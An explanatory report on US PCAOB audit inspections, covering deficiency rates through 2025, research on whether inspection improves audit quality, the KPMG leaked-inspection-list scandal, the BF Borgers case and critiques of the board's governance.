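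Some firms outside the Big Four had very high deficiency rates in the 2010s. Inspectors found fault with 39% of the audits they examined at BDO USA in 2017, the firm's first rate below 50% since 2011 (Whitehouse, 2019).

The recent figures, which are easier to follow, come from Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chair inspectors are seeing significant improvements in audits by largest firms* for 2020 to 2023 and from Jha for later years. Each year is the year of inspection, so most of the audit work was done up to a year earlier.

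| Year of inspection | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

The board's staff associate the rise with the pandemic and attribute the fall in 2024 to changes the larger firms had made, including more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. These explanations are plausible, but they are based on the staff's inspections and conversations with the firms, and the staff did not test them against other causes.

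Rates at individual firms moved much more sharply than the averages. The rate at Ernst & Young (EY) rose from 21% in 2021 to 46% in 2022 (Brasseur, 2024), then fell to 37%, 28% and finally 5%. PwC's rose from under 4% in 2021 to 18% in 2023.

On August 13, 2026, the board published its 2025 reports on the six largest firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The other two did much worse, with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, although BDO had improved from 86% in two years.

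Smaller American firms also improved. Among those outside the global networks, the rate fell from 52% to 18% at firms with yearly inspections and from 53% to 32% at the rest. Foreign firms had mixed results. The rate rose from 24% to 26% at members of the global networks, and fell from 76% to a still high 58% at independent firms.

### The faults that keep coming back

Weak testing of internal controls is a persistent problem. Auditors often fail to test the most important control, or they confirm that a manager reviewed some figures but don't find out what the review involved. Some auditors of smaller companies did not check whether one person could both prepare and post accounting entries without anyone else's approval.

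A mistake of this kind can cause others in the same audit. If a company's controls work well, its auditor can reasonably check fewer transactions. An auditor who wrongly assumes the controls work will check too few, as happened in Deloitte's audit of the consumer staples company.

Revenue is another frequent source of deficiencies. Inspectors look at it often because investors care about it and the rules on when a company can record a sale are complicated. In some audits inspected in 2024, auditors used software to compare revenue with other data, noticed that some of the data had nothing to do with revenue, but did not consider what this meant for their test.

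Estimates are hard to audit because no invoice or bank statement can confirm them. A bank must estimate how many of its loans will go bad, and a company that buys another must estimate what the acquired assets are worth. Managers may prefer a flattering number, and the board's staff warn that auditors can anchor on it and give too little weight to contrary evidence. In 2007 Wolosky reported that small audit firms were failing to test the values that companies assigned to acquired assets, and business combinations were still among the most common problem areas in 2024.

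### What the deficiency rate does not measure

At firms inspected every year, inspectors choose about three-quarters of the audits they review based on risk rather than at random. The rate is therefore not a fair estimate of the share of all audits that are bad.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. A firm audits 200 companies, 40 of them risky and 160 ordinary. Its work is deficient in 12 of the risky audits (30%) and 8 of the ordinary ones (5%), so its true deficiency rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

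Inspectors choose 50 audits, 30 risky and 20 ordinary. If these are typical of their groups, the inspectors find deficiencies in nine of the risky audits and one of the ordinary ones. They report ten deficient audits out of 50, or 20%, which is double the true rate.

The next year, the firm's work is just as good as before, but inspectors choose ten risky audits and 40 ordinary ones. They find three deficient risky audits and two deficient ordinary ones, so the reported rate falls to 10%, which makes it look as if the firm has halved its deficiencies.

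The effect of targeting risky audits varies from year to year. In 2024, the staff expected 37% of the audits chosen for risk to be deficient, compared with 19% of those chosen at random. But in 2023 the rates were almost identical, at 40% and 39%. Perhaps the signs of risk that inspectors used that year didn't predict deficiencies well. The random samples are also small (12 audits at Deloitte), so a few findings can change the result considerably.

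Inspectors see only part of each audit and can miss deficiencies elsewhere, so even a random sample of audits would understate the true deficiency rate. Targeting tends to push the measured rate too high, and nobody outside the board has enough information to correct for both effects.

The rate also depends on where inspectors draw the line between a serious deficiency and a lesser one. From 2023 to 2024, the share of randomly chosen audits in which they found at least one fault rose from 67% to 76%, while the share with a fault serious enough for Part I.A fell from 39% to 19%. The published figures are consistent with firms fixing their worst problems and neglecting minor ones, but also with inspectors becoming more willing to treat a fault as minor.

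For reasons like these, the board warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or between firms. It also inspects different small firms each year.

In a deficient audit, the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. The company's accounts may still be right. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public filings but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. After a finding, the audit firm often does the missing work, which can confirm the original opinion or uncover an error that forces the company to restate its accounts.

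The former board member writing for the Cato Institute thinks the deficiency rate mostly measures paperwork, and that inspectors penalise auditors who reached the right conclusion but did not document every step. The former member's evidence is that deficiency rates had risen while the share of companies restating their accounts had fallen over the past decade.

This criticism has some merit, because inspectors reading a file can't always tell whether an auditor skipped a test or only failed to document it. But restatements are also a poor measure of audit quality. A company restates its accounts only if somebody discovers the error, and weak audits make discovery less likely. An auditor may also skip a test for years without consequence, until a client has something to hide. The three deficiencies at Deloitte went beyond missing paperwork, because in each case the auditors had accepted figures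 or dates without adequately checking them.

Finally, the rate counts every inspected audit equally, regardless of the company's size. The Big Four audit about 80% of the market value of American listed companies, but the six largest firms together accounted for only 312 of the 780 audits that inspectors examined in 2025. The rate for all firms is therefore a better guide to the work of small companies' auditors than to the safety of most investors' money. The Big Four's rate is a better guide to that safety, though it also ignores company size.

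### How much to make of the fall in 2025

The Big Four's drop from 20% to 8% was twice as large as the previous year's, and Kramer doubts that better auditing can explain all of it. If the earlier trend had continued, their rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Kramer calculates that the odds of a drop this large happening by chance were about 1 in 14,000, and about 1 in 6,000 for EY alone.

These odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but the result could reflect better audits, easier selections or more lenient inspectors. A shift towards random selection does not seem to be the reason, at least at Deloitte, where inspectors chose 48 audits for risk and 12 at random in both years. They could still have chosen easier audits within the risky group.

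The SEC had recently replaced most of the board's members, and Kramer suspects that the board removed findings its staff had proposed. The main clue is the dates on the four reports, which were all the same in 2025. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Challenges by PwC and EY could explain the later dates. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process, and even a successful challenge might only mean that the staff had been wrong.

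The figures for other firms, published in October, complicate this suspicion. Special treatment for the Big Four would not explain why smaller American firms improved so much. Greater leniency towards all firms could explain it, but that would probably also have lowered the rate for foreign members of the global networks, and that rate rose slightly.

EY said its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the board was still trying to identify what had produced the improvement. Audit committees could help settle the matter by asking their auditors which findings appeared in the draft reports but not in the final ones, and the board's rules allow the firms to answer.

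## Whether inspection made audits better

A falling deficiency rate is weak evidence that inspection works, because firms under regular review may get better at auditing or only at passing reviews, and the rate would fall either way. Kramer, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also suspects the inspectors of going easy on firms. Peer reviewers reported fewer problems over time too. Löhlein cites three studies in which the average passing review listed 3.06 weaknesses in 1980–1986, 1.44 in 1985–1999 and 1.04 in 1997–2003, the period of the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

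Researchers have therefore looked for the effects of inspection in the accounts of the audited companies, but the timing makes those effects hard to isolate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced inspection along with new auditing standards, new penalties and auditors' opinions on internal controls. Andersen had also just collapsed, which must have scared its competitors. If audits improved after 2003, any of these could be the reason. There is also no obvious comparison group, because the board inspects every firm that audits an American listed company, as *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) points out.

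### Measuring quality without the working papers

Outsiders cannot read an auditor's working papers, so most researchers judge audits by their public traces.

| Measure | What it is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Corrections to accounts that a company has already published, which suggest that its auditor missed an error | Weak audits also leave errors undiscovered |
| Abnormal accruals | Differences between profit and cash that a company's ordinary business does not explain | An unusual but honest company has them too |
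| Going-concern opinions | Auditors' warnings that a company may not survive the coming year | An auditor can give too many warnings as well as too few |
| Investors' response to earnings | How far a share price moves when profit differs from expectations | Investors may trust accounts that are wrong |

A company that delivers goods in December and collects the money in February records the profit in the first year and the cash in the second. The difference between profit and cash is an accrual. Many accruals depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, so managers who want to make the accounts look better often adjust those estimates. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals for each company and subtract it from the actual level. If the remainder is large in either direction, managers may have manipulated the figures and the auditor may have allowed it.

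To measure investors' response, researchers estimate how much a company's share price moves for a given surprise in profit, which is called the "earnings response coefficient". Suppose a company's profit beats expectations by an amount equal to 1% of its share price, and the price rises by 2%. The coefficient is 2. If a surprise of the same size moves the price by 3% after inspectors have visited the company's auditor, the coefficient is now 3, and investors seem to have more faith in the reported profit.

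All four measures are crude, so a result is more convincing if it appears in several of them. It also helps to compare auditors who differ in little except whether they could be inspected.

### Auditors beyond the inspectors' reach

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies registered with the SEC, but some governments have refused to let it. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used the auditors it couldn't inspect as the missing comparison group, since they also worked for SEC-registered companies. Lamoreaux found that the auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better audits.

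Both groups worked under American securities law, so the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably doesn't explain the difference. But governments that keep American inspectors out may also differ in how well they supervise auditors themselves, which could affect audit quality.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB International Inspection Program Improve Audit Quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. The PCAOB had no authority over these companies' audits and would not inspect them, but the audits still improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. An audit firm that only wanted to impress the inspectors would have had no reason to improve these audits, so it is more likely that inspection changed how the firm worked in general.

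Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used the fact that inspections did not start everywhere at once. According to DeFond and Lennox's description of an early version of the study, the board inspected most American audit firms before most foreign ones. If the general mood after Enron had restored investors' trust, trust should have returned for all companies at about the same time. Instead, Gipper and colleagues found that the earnings response coefficient rose after a company's auditor had been inspected. This is good evidence that inspection made accounts more credible, but it doesn't show that they became more accurate, since investors may simply have been reassured that there was an inspector.

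If investors trust a company's accounts more, the company should find it easier to raise money. Shroff tested this using foreign auditors that the board began to inspect in 2005 because they had at least one client registered with the SEC. According to the finance magazine CFO, the study covered 35 countries, and companies responded to the increased oversight by raising additional outside finance equal to 0.5% of their assets and increasing capital spending by 0.3% of assets. These amounts are believable, but many things besides the auditor affect a company's decision to raise money or invest.

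### Internal controls after 2010

The most detailed American evidence concerns auditors' opinions on internal controls. An auditor must give an adverse opinion if it finds a material weakness, meaning a gap in the controls big enough to let a serious error into the accounts. Among clients whose controls were audited by Big Four firms, the share given adverse opinions fell from 10.0% in 2005 to 1.9% in 2010.

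The SEC suspected that auditors had stopped finding weaknesses in companies' controls, though companies might instead have fixed them. DeFond and Lennox checked this by looking at companies that later had to correct material errors in their accounts, and whose controls had therefore presumably failed. The Big Four gave 19.9% of such clients an adverse opinion in 2005 but only 3.8% in 2010, so the SEC's suspicion was evidently right.

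This decline happened under the board's supervision, and the board may have contributed to it. Companies had complained that the first standard for auditing controls was wasteful. The board used its 2006 inspections to see whether auditors were working efficiently, concluded that they were not, and in 2007 adopted a less demanding standard. In 2010 it told inspectors to concentrate instead on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. Inspectors found faults of this kind in under 4% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2010 and in almost 33% by 2013.

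DeFond and Lennox then asked whether the most criticized firms changed the most. They collected 13,933 opinions on internal controls for financial years 2010 to 2013, 11,778 of them from the Big Four. For each firm, they calculated the share of inspected audits with faults in the testing of controls, and looked at the opinions the firm issued between that inspection report and the next. They adjusted for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

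A firm had a 2.0% chance of giving a client an adverse opinion after a report with a low rate of such faults (the 10th percentile), and a 5.2% chance after a report with a high rate (the 90th percentile).

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that auditors reacted to criticism by issuing more adverse opinions without doing better work. Criticised firms became more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were wrong at the time, so at least some of the additional opinions were deserved. Inspectors were no more lenient with firms that had issued more adverse opinions before the inspection. Audit fees also rose after critical reports, which suggests that auditors were working more hours, although the rise was statistically significant only at firms inspected yearly. The journal version of the study (DeFond and Lennox 2017) has the same main findings.

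The improvement was only partial. In 2013, Big Four auditors gave adverse opinions on internal controls to 9.0% of the clients that later corrected material errors, more than double the 2010 figure but less than half the 2005 one. The rest had received clean opinions. Auditors seem to have responded to what the inspectors were looking for, first when the board wanted cheaper audits of controls and later when it wanted more thorough ones.

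### Effects on single audits and their neighbours

Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, examined what happened after inspectors found a serious deficiency in an audit. The firm put more effort into that client's audit, and the client became more likely to change auditors. The firm also put more effort into uninspected audits handled by the same partner or office. Inspectors see only a small fraction of all audits, so they would achieve little if firms improved only the ones inspected.

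Researchers who study individual audits need the board's cooperation, because the board does not name the companies whose audits it inspects. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, the board hired Aobdia as a research fellow with access to its confidential inspection data for 2003 to 2013. The board must approve its fellows' research topics but does not review their conclusions. So some of the best evidence on whether the board works comes from people it selected, using data that its critics cannot check. That evidence should still count, but its limits are a reason to value studies that use public data.

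Extra effort may also fade. Large audit firms inspect some of their own audits, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that audit teams can often predict which ones the firm will select and concentrate their effort on those. Effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating. If the rating is bad, the team works harder on that client's later audits, and the client's accounts improve, but only at firms where the PCAOB has not found the internal inspection programme deficient. At least in this case, internal checks and outside oversight therefore seem to work better together than either would alone.

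Auditors may also be able to predict which audits the board will inspect. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* used public records of the board's searches of company filings to work out which companies interested it. The searches varied predictably with events such as those flagged during an audit. A firm that can predict the board's choices can put its best people on those audits. The board also selects some audits at random each year, which partly guards against this.

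Firms can also anticipate which subjects inspectors will examine. *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation* argues, based partly on discussions with a former Big Four partner, that auditors probably shifted their attention towards the areas that interest the PCAOB. If they did so by giving other areas less attention, some of the measured improvement came with worse work in areas that nobody was measuring.

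### The small auditors that left

Inspection can raise the average quality of audits without improving any auditor, if the worst ones quit. Almost half of America's small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies between 2002 and 2004, according to a 2011 study by DeFond and Lennox that Löhlein reviews. Inspections of small firms had barely begun, so most of those that left had probably never been inspected. The prospect of registration, inspection and paperwork was enough to make them leave.

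The firms that left had more weaknesses on record, and more serious ones, than those that stayed. They were also less likely to give going-concern opinions, which DeFond and Lennox took as a sign that these firms gave in to clients. A company in trouble doesn't want its auditor to say publicly that it may go bankrupt, and a small firm may not be able to afford to lose the client. Daugherty, Dickins and Tervo (2011) likewise found that weak firms resigned from public clients because complying with the rules cost them more than the work was worth.

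When weak firms leave, average audit quality can rise without any firm improving. In an invented example, ten small firms have the same number of clients each. Five do adequate work on 90% of their audits and the other five on 60%, for an average of 75%. If the weaker five leave, the average rises to 90%, but their former clients get better audits only if stronger firms take them on.

The exits probably did raise quality, because both the records and the audit opinions of the firms that left suggest they were worse. Daugherty and colleagues also found that companies that dismissed a deficient auditor tended to hire one with a clean report. But part of the benefit came from making the work unattractive, which must have cost some companies money. Companies that use small audit firms generally pay much lower fees and want less thorough audits, so many that lost their auditor probably had to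 buy more auditing than they wanted. The extra auditing may have been good for their investors, who did not choose how much to buy.

The exits also complicate any comparison of small firms before and after 2003. Gramling, Krishnan and Zhang (2011) avoided part of the problem by following firms that were inspected between 2004 and 2006. After inspection, firms with deficiencies became more likely to give going-concern opinions to struggling clients. Gunny and Zhang (2013), however, found no link between inspection results and the tendency to give such opinions. They did find that clients of auditors with serious deficiencies in their inspection reports had worse accounts, as judged by abnormal accruals and restatements. This suggests that inspectors can recognise a bad auditor, but it does not show that inspection improves one.

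Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia (2011) compared the accounts of Big Four clients in the year before an inspection report with those in the two years after it. Abnormal accruals fell after both the first and the second round of reports. The comparison included no uninspected firms, so other changes in those years could have caused the fall.

### What clients and investors learned

Hilary and Lennox found that companies left auditors that had received bad peer-review opinions. Lennox and Pittman (2010) looked for the same reaction to PCAOB reports on smaller audit firms and did not find it. A firm's market share did not depend on how many weaknesses the inspectors had listed. On this evidence, clients learned less from the government's reports than they had from the profession's own.

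The design of the reports may explain this. Unlike peer reviews, PCAOB reports give no overall grade, and they leave out most criticism of quality controls. Readers also find the reports hard to interpret. In an experiment by Wainberg and colleagues (2013), experienced managers choosing an auditor focused on descriptions of individual bad audits and neglected the statistics on how common such audits were.

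Other researchers have found that clients do react. Daugherty and colleagues and Abbott, Gunny and Zhang (2013) both linked unfavourable reports to clients dismissing their auditors. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang counted only reports in which inspectors had found departures from accounting rules, which may be the kind of fault that clients care about. Offermanns and Peek (2011) studied 358 reports from 2005 to 2010 and found that the share prices of an auditor's clients moved when the board published a report on that auditor. The movement was about 29% as large as the usual reaction to an announcement of profits, which is large for a document that does not name the clients.

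Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a working paper from the PCAOB's research programme. Some auditors have so few public clients that a reader can work out which company a report describes. These companies' share prices rose after good reports and fell after bad ones, while the share prices of companies that readers could not identify did not react. This supports Brown's case for naming companies. It also confirms the board's fear of moving share prices, although prices should fall when investors learn bad news that is true.

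This evidence doesn't settle whether audits improved, because a client may ignore an inspection report that the auditor takes very seriously. Auditors whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed in 2015 said that clients had little interest in the details, but that bad inspection results hurt the auditors' own pay and chances of promotion. Peer review may have been more useful to companies choosing an auditor, while inspection may have done more to change how auditors worked afterward.

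### What inspectors and auditors think

In *Insights into Auditor Public Oversight Boards*, Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors from boards in 20 countries, about 27% of those boards' inspection staff. Inspectors see the working papers and watch firms over several years, so they know things that researchers with public data can only infer. But they were judging the value of their own jobs, and Hanlon and Shroff acknowledge that this probably biased their answers.

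Most inspectors (78%) said that auditors frequently or very frequently adjusted their procedures because of inspections. The table lists how often inspectors had seen particular changes.

| Change by the audit firm | Inspectors who saw it frequently or very frequently |
|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Training across the firm | 83% |
| More testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of managers' estimates | 64% |
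| Removing weaker partners from audits of public companies | 39% |
| Changing how the firm pays partners | 30% |

Inspectors most often reported more documentation, which fits the complaint that inspection produces paperwork. But almost two-thirds also reported more testing, and a firm that removes a partner from its public clients is changing more than its paperwork.

Hanlon and Shroff compared inspectors' answers with clients' accounts. After inspections began, abnormal accruals fell more in places where inspectors reported more testing, more training or the removal of weak partners. They also fell more where inspectors reported more documentation. The extra paperwork may have had some value, or firms that improved their files may also have been improving other things.

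When asked why auditors respond, 80% of the inspectors agreed that firms want to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74% agreed that they want to avoid penalties. The first motive may be weaker under most of the world's boards, because their governments forbid them to publish findings about named firms. A majority of inspectors thought that boards had more authority than peer reviewers and a culture better suited to finding faults. When auditors did not respond, inspectors often said it was because they believed the mistake was a one-off or wanted to keep fees low.

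Only 8% of the inspectors surveyed said that auditors never "fix" closed files before an inspection, though another 48% thought it rare. Only a third said that auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections. Inspection had a weaker effect on accounts where inspectors thought such leaks were more common.

Auditors have been much harsher. Westermann and colleagues (2019), whom Hanlon and Shroff cite, concluded from surveys and interviews that inspections had driven firms to manage impressions and adopt "functionally stupid" practices. In a survey by Daugherty and Tervo (2010), large firms thought that inspections had improved audits, but small firms did not. Former inspectors have criticisms too. According to Starling Insights' *Shortcomings in the US PCAOB's Inspection Process* (2023), Maksymov and Westermann surveyed 25 people who had inspected for the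 PCAOB between 2004 and 2021 and used their answers to propose several improvements.

Inspectors and auditors both have an obvious interest in the answer they give. Inspectors have the advantage of seeing many firms, while an auditor may be judging the whole system by one unpleasant visit.

### Results from other countries, and the price

If inspection improves audits in general, it should do so outside America too. Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, compared countries as they set up boards over two decades. They measured the change in audit quality in each country that created a board, then subtracted the change over the same period in countries that had not yet created one. They found some evidence of improvement, but it depended on the measure of quality and how they set up the comparison.

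Ulrike Thuerheimer, one of the researchers, has said more simply that the boards enhanced audit quality. Amsterdam Business School's *How Jurisdictions Oversee Auditors* (2026) gives a more cautious summary that is closer to the paper. It advises care in interpreting the positive effects, and calls the links between audit quality and features such as enforcement and the disclosure of findings "mixed but suggestive". The difference has some practical importance because the European Commission began consulting on reform of audit supervision in September 2025 and Thuerheimer has advised its staff.

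The weaker international result is consistent with the American one, because countries use the name "oversight board" for different kinds of bodies. A board that rarely inspects, publishes nothing and fines nobody is unlikely to achieve what the PCAOB has. Still, the international result means that creating a board does not guarantee better audits.

There may also be less room for improvement than the deficiency rates imply. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, argue that auditors' opinions are extremely accurate, even though inspectors were reporting deficiencies in 46% of audits. They estimate that the market value lost when companies disclose material restatements is about 2.5 basis points a year, or $25 for every $100,000 of shares. This estimate covers only errors that came to light and leaves out the benefit of deterring fraud. The loss could also be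 low because oversight is working. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that nearly half of all audits were worthless.

Any improvement has to be weighed against its cost. Audit fees at the largest firms rose after critical inspection reports, and companies paid them. The former board member writing for the Cato Institute says the PCAOB's budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025, before a 9% cut for 2026, and proposes that inspectors examine fewer audits at firms whose quality controls they have already found effective. This would save money, but Aobdia's results suggest that it could also reduce auditors' effort, because findings on individual audits led partners and offices to work harder on their other audits.

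### Inspection, penalties and standards

New standards cannot explain all of the improvement. The standard for auditing internal controls had been in force since 2007. DeFond and Lennox compared firms that were subject to it in the same years, and found that the firms that inspectors criticised most changed most. The companies that Fung and colleagues studied were outside the American rules, yet their audits improved after their auditor was inspected. These findings are the best reasons to believe that inspection itself has an effect.

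The effect of inspection is much harder to separate from the effect of threatened punishment. Auditors who read a PCAOB inspector's comments know that the enforcement division may act next. When a foreign government keeps inspectors out, the board also has a harder time finding violations to punish. Lamoreaux's comparison therefore measures the combined effect of inspection and potential penalties. The inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff's survey thought that both publicity and penalties mattered, but their answers are too close to show which mattered more.

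There is fairly strong evidence that inspectors with guaranteed access, working for a body that can publish their findings and punish the firm, make auditors work harder and probably better, especially on whatever the inspectors are examining that year. The evidence does not show how much of this a body with access but no power to punish could achieve. It also does not show how the PCAOB compares with a stricter form of peer review, such as the one the Public Oversight Board proposed in 2002, because Congress replaced the old system before anyone could try it.

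## How the American board was compromised and contested

Inspection encourages audit firms to improve their work, but also to find out in advance which audits the inspectors will examine. Between 2015 and 2017, some of KPMG's most senior American partners learned which of the firm's audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from inside the PCAOB.

### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. The firm made better inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG.

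According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, Sweet arrived at KPMG in May 2015 with confidential files on a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect that year and the criteria it used to choose them. On Sweet's first day, David Middendorf, the national head of audit quality, asked over lunch whether a particular bank was on the list. Sweet later testified that, the next day, Middendorf told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days Sweet sent the full list to his supervisor, Thomas Whittle, who forwarded it to Middendorf.

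That list came too late for KPMG to change its files, because the firm had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits. Instead, Whittle had Sweet tell some partners why the board had chosen their audits, so that they could prepare better answers for the inspectors. Sweet also gave the board's selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the 2016 inspections.

In 2016 KPMG got the names in time through Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's whom he had persuaded the firm to hire. She had sent him confidential information while she was still an inspector. In March Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. The SEC alleged in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) that Wada was looking for a job at KPMG.

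KPMG had already signed its opinions on the 13 companies, but it could still edit the audit files because the 45 days allowed for assembling them had not run out. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and proposed changes for the audit teams to make. David Britt, another partner, hid the purpose of the review by telling colleagues that it was routine work on 35 banks.

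The scheme worked. Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they did not. The board even singled out two audits whose papers Sweet had reviewed, judging them so good that it wanted to know why. After learning of the leak, it inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found that six had deficiencies in how KPMG had audited loan allowances. These were different banks, so the comparison is imperfect, but KPMG had clearly not fixed the problem.

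The PCAOB learned of the scheme from KPMG. In February 2017 Wada passed on what Holder took to be the final list for that year, with 47 names. Middendorf called it "too good not to use". When Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the board. If Sweet had been more discreet, the inspectors might have gone on crediting KPMG with an improvement that was partly fake.

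The $50 million penalty KPMG paid also covered widespread cheating on the firm's internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Auditors had shared answers, including for training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier audit failure. Some had also lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and passed with under 25% of their answers correct.

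Britt, Holder, Sweet and Whittle pleaded guilty to federal charges, and a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of fraud. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to Treasury & Risk's *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets a Year and a Day in Prison* (2019), and Holder served eight months. But in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) describes how the ruling undid the convictions, ending with Holder's. Middendorf's lawyer said his client had never committed a crime.

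Some professional penalties remained. The SEC barred all six from practising before it, and most lost or gave up their accounting licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). The PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise them, its largest penalty on an individual in a settled case. Still, a regulator that relies on surprise probably needs a law that makes leaking its plans a crime, since general fraud law did not cover this leak.

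KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days, and the board has tightened its data security and opened an ethics tip line. These changes make the scheme harder to repeat, but they leave its main cause in place. The board needs inspectors who understand large audits, and the firms they inspect might offer them their next job.

### How BF Borgers stayed in business

Inspectors were misled in the KPMG case, but they had accurate information for years about BF Borgers, a small firm in a Denver suburb. The PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) reports that they found deficiencies in eight of the nine audits they examined in 2019 and all ten in 2021. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that they found deficiencies in all 11 in 2022.

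The faults were basic. In one audit, the firm did little to test revenue beyond comparing it with the previous year's figure and with the client's own information system. In another, it carried out much of the work after releasing its opinion. Yet between the 2019 and 2021 inspections, the firm grew from 80 public clients to 168, and one partner was responsible for 147 audits.

A second auditor must review each audit before the firm releases its opinion. At BF Borgers, two people reviewed about 96% of the public-company audits, and the inspectors thought neither had the necessary knowledge. The reviewers recorded their approval through a shared login that other staff could use, including the partners whose work they were reviewing.

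BF Borgers kept attracting clients and dominated the 2021 rankings for new public clients, according to Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*. Foley, of the *Financial Times*, reported that it eventually had the eighth-most clients of any American audit firm but only 50 staff, ten of them certified public accountants.

Some clients may not have known how bad the firm was. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* argues that inspection reports and disciplinary orders come out too late to be much use. The report on the firm's 2021 inspection is dated December 22, 2022, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act kept the report's criticism of the firm's leadership and workloads secret for at least another year. Other clients may have known and wanted an undemanding auditor, in which case faster publication would not have driven them away.

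Canada's audit regulator barred BF Borgers from working there in 2023. The firm kept working in the United States until May 3, 2024, when the SEC (2024) permanently suspended it and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, and fined them $14 million. The SEC found that staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new work, including records of planning meetings that never took place. The case covered more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. At least 75% of the filings that relied on the firm's work included audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards. Both the firm and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings.

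All of those filings came after inspectors had found eight of nine audits deficient in 2019. A regulator can have reasons to go slowly. Bad work is not proof of fraud, the board's investigators may have been building a case in private, and closing a firm hurts its clients. When BF Borgers was closed, more than 170 companies suddenly had to find a new auditor. But as the firm's client list grew, so did the number of companies a closure would hurt, and the board could have tried to stop that growth without proving fraud.

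According to the former board member writing for the Cato Institute, about 27% of the board's enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor matters, such as filing a form a few days late. These orders accounted for only 6% of penalties by value. But people who think the board is too harsh and people who think it is too lenient could both reasonably object that it pursued late filings while BF Borgers was still signing audit opinions.

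### The 2010 ruling and the case against the board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally allowed only the SEC to remove board members, and only for good cause. The president, in turn, could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that this double protection unconstitutionally limited the president's control of the executive branch. It struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue, so the SEC can replace members without showing that they did anything wrong.

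The ruling did not satisfy the board's critics. The former board member complains that the PCAOB is a private corporation with the power to tax listed companies, so it needs neither Congress nor the audit firms to approve its income. The SEC must approve the budget, but the former member says it approved large increases year after year. In 2004 the board spent over $500,000 per employee, compared with $200,000 at the body that oversaw American stockbrokers. By 2025 its budget exceeded that of the federal agency regulating the derivatives market.

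The former member also argues that power inside the board is too concentrated. Its chair serves as chief executive, and only the chair can call a meeting. A 2021 review commissioned by the SEC found that the other members' role had been unclear since the board began. Many audit firms share the complaint about paperwork. The accounting firm RSM told the board in May 2026 that inspections should look at whether auditors had "exercised sound judgment in critical areas" rather than at minor technical faults, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

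The former member would prefer to move the board's work into the SEC within three years, which would put its funding under Congress. Failing that, the SEC could take over enforcement and the board could separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

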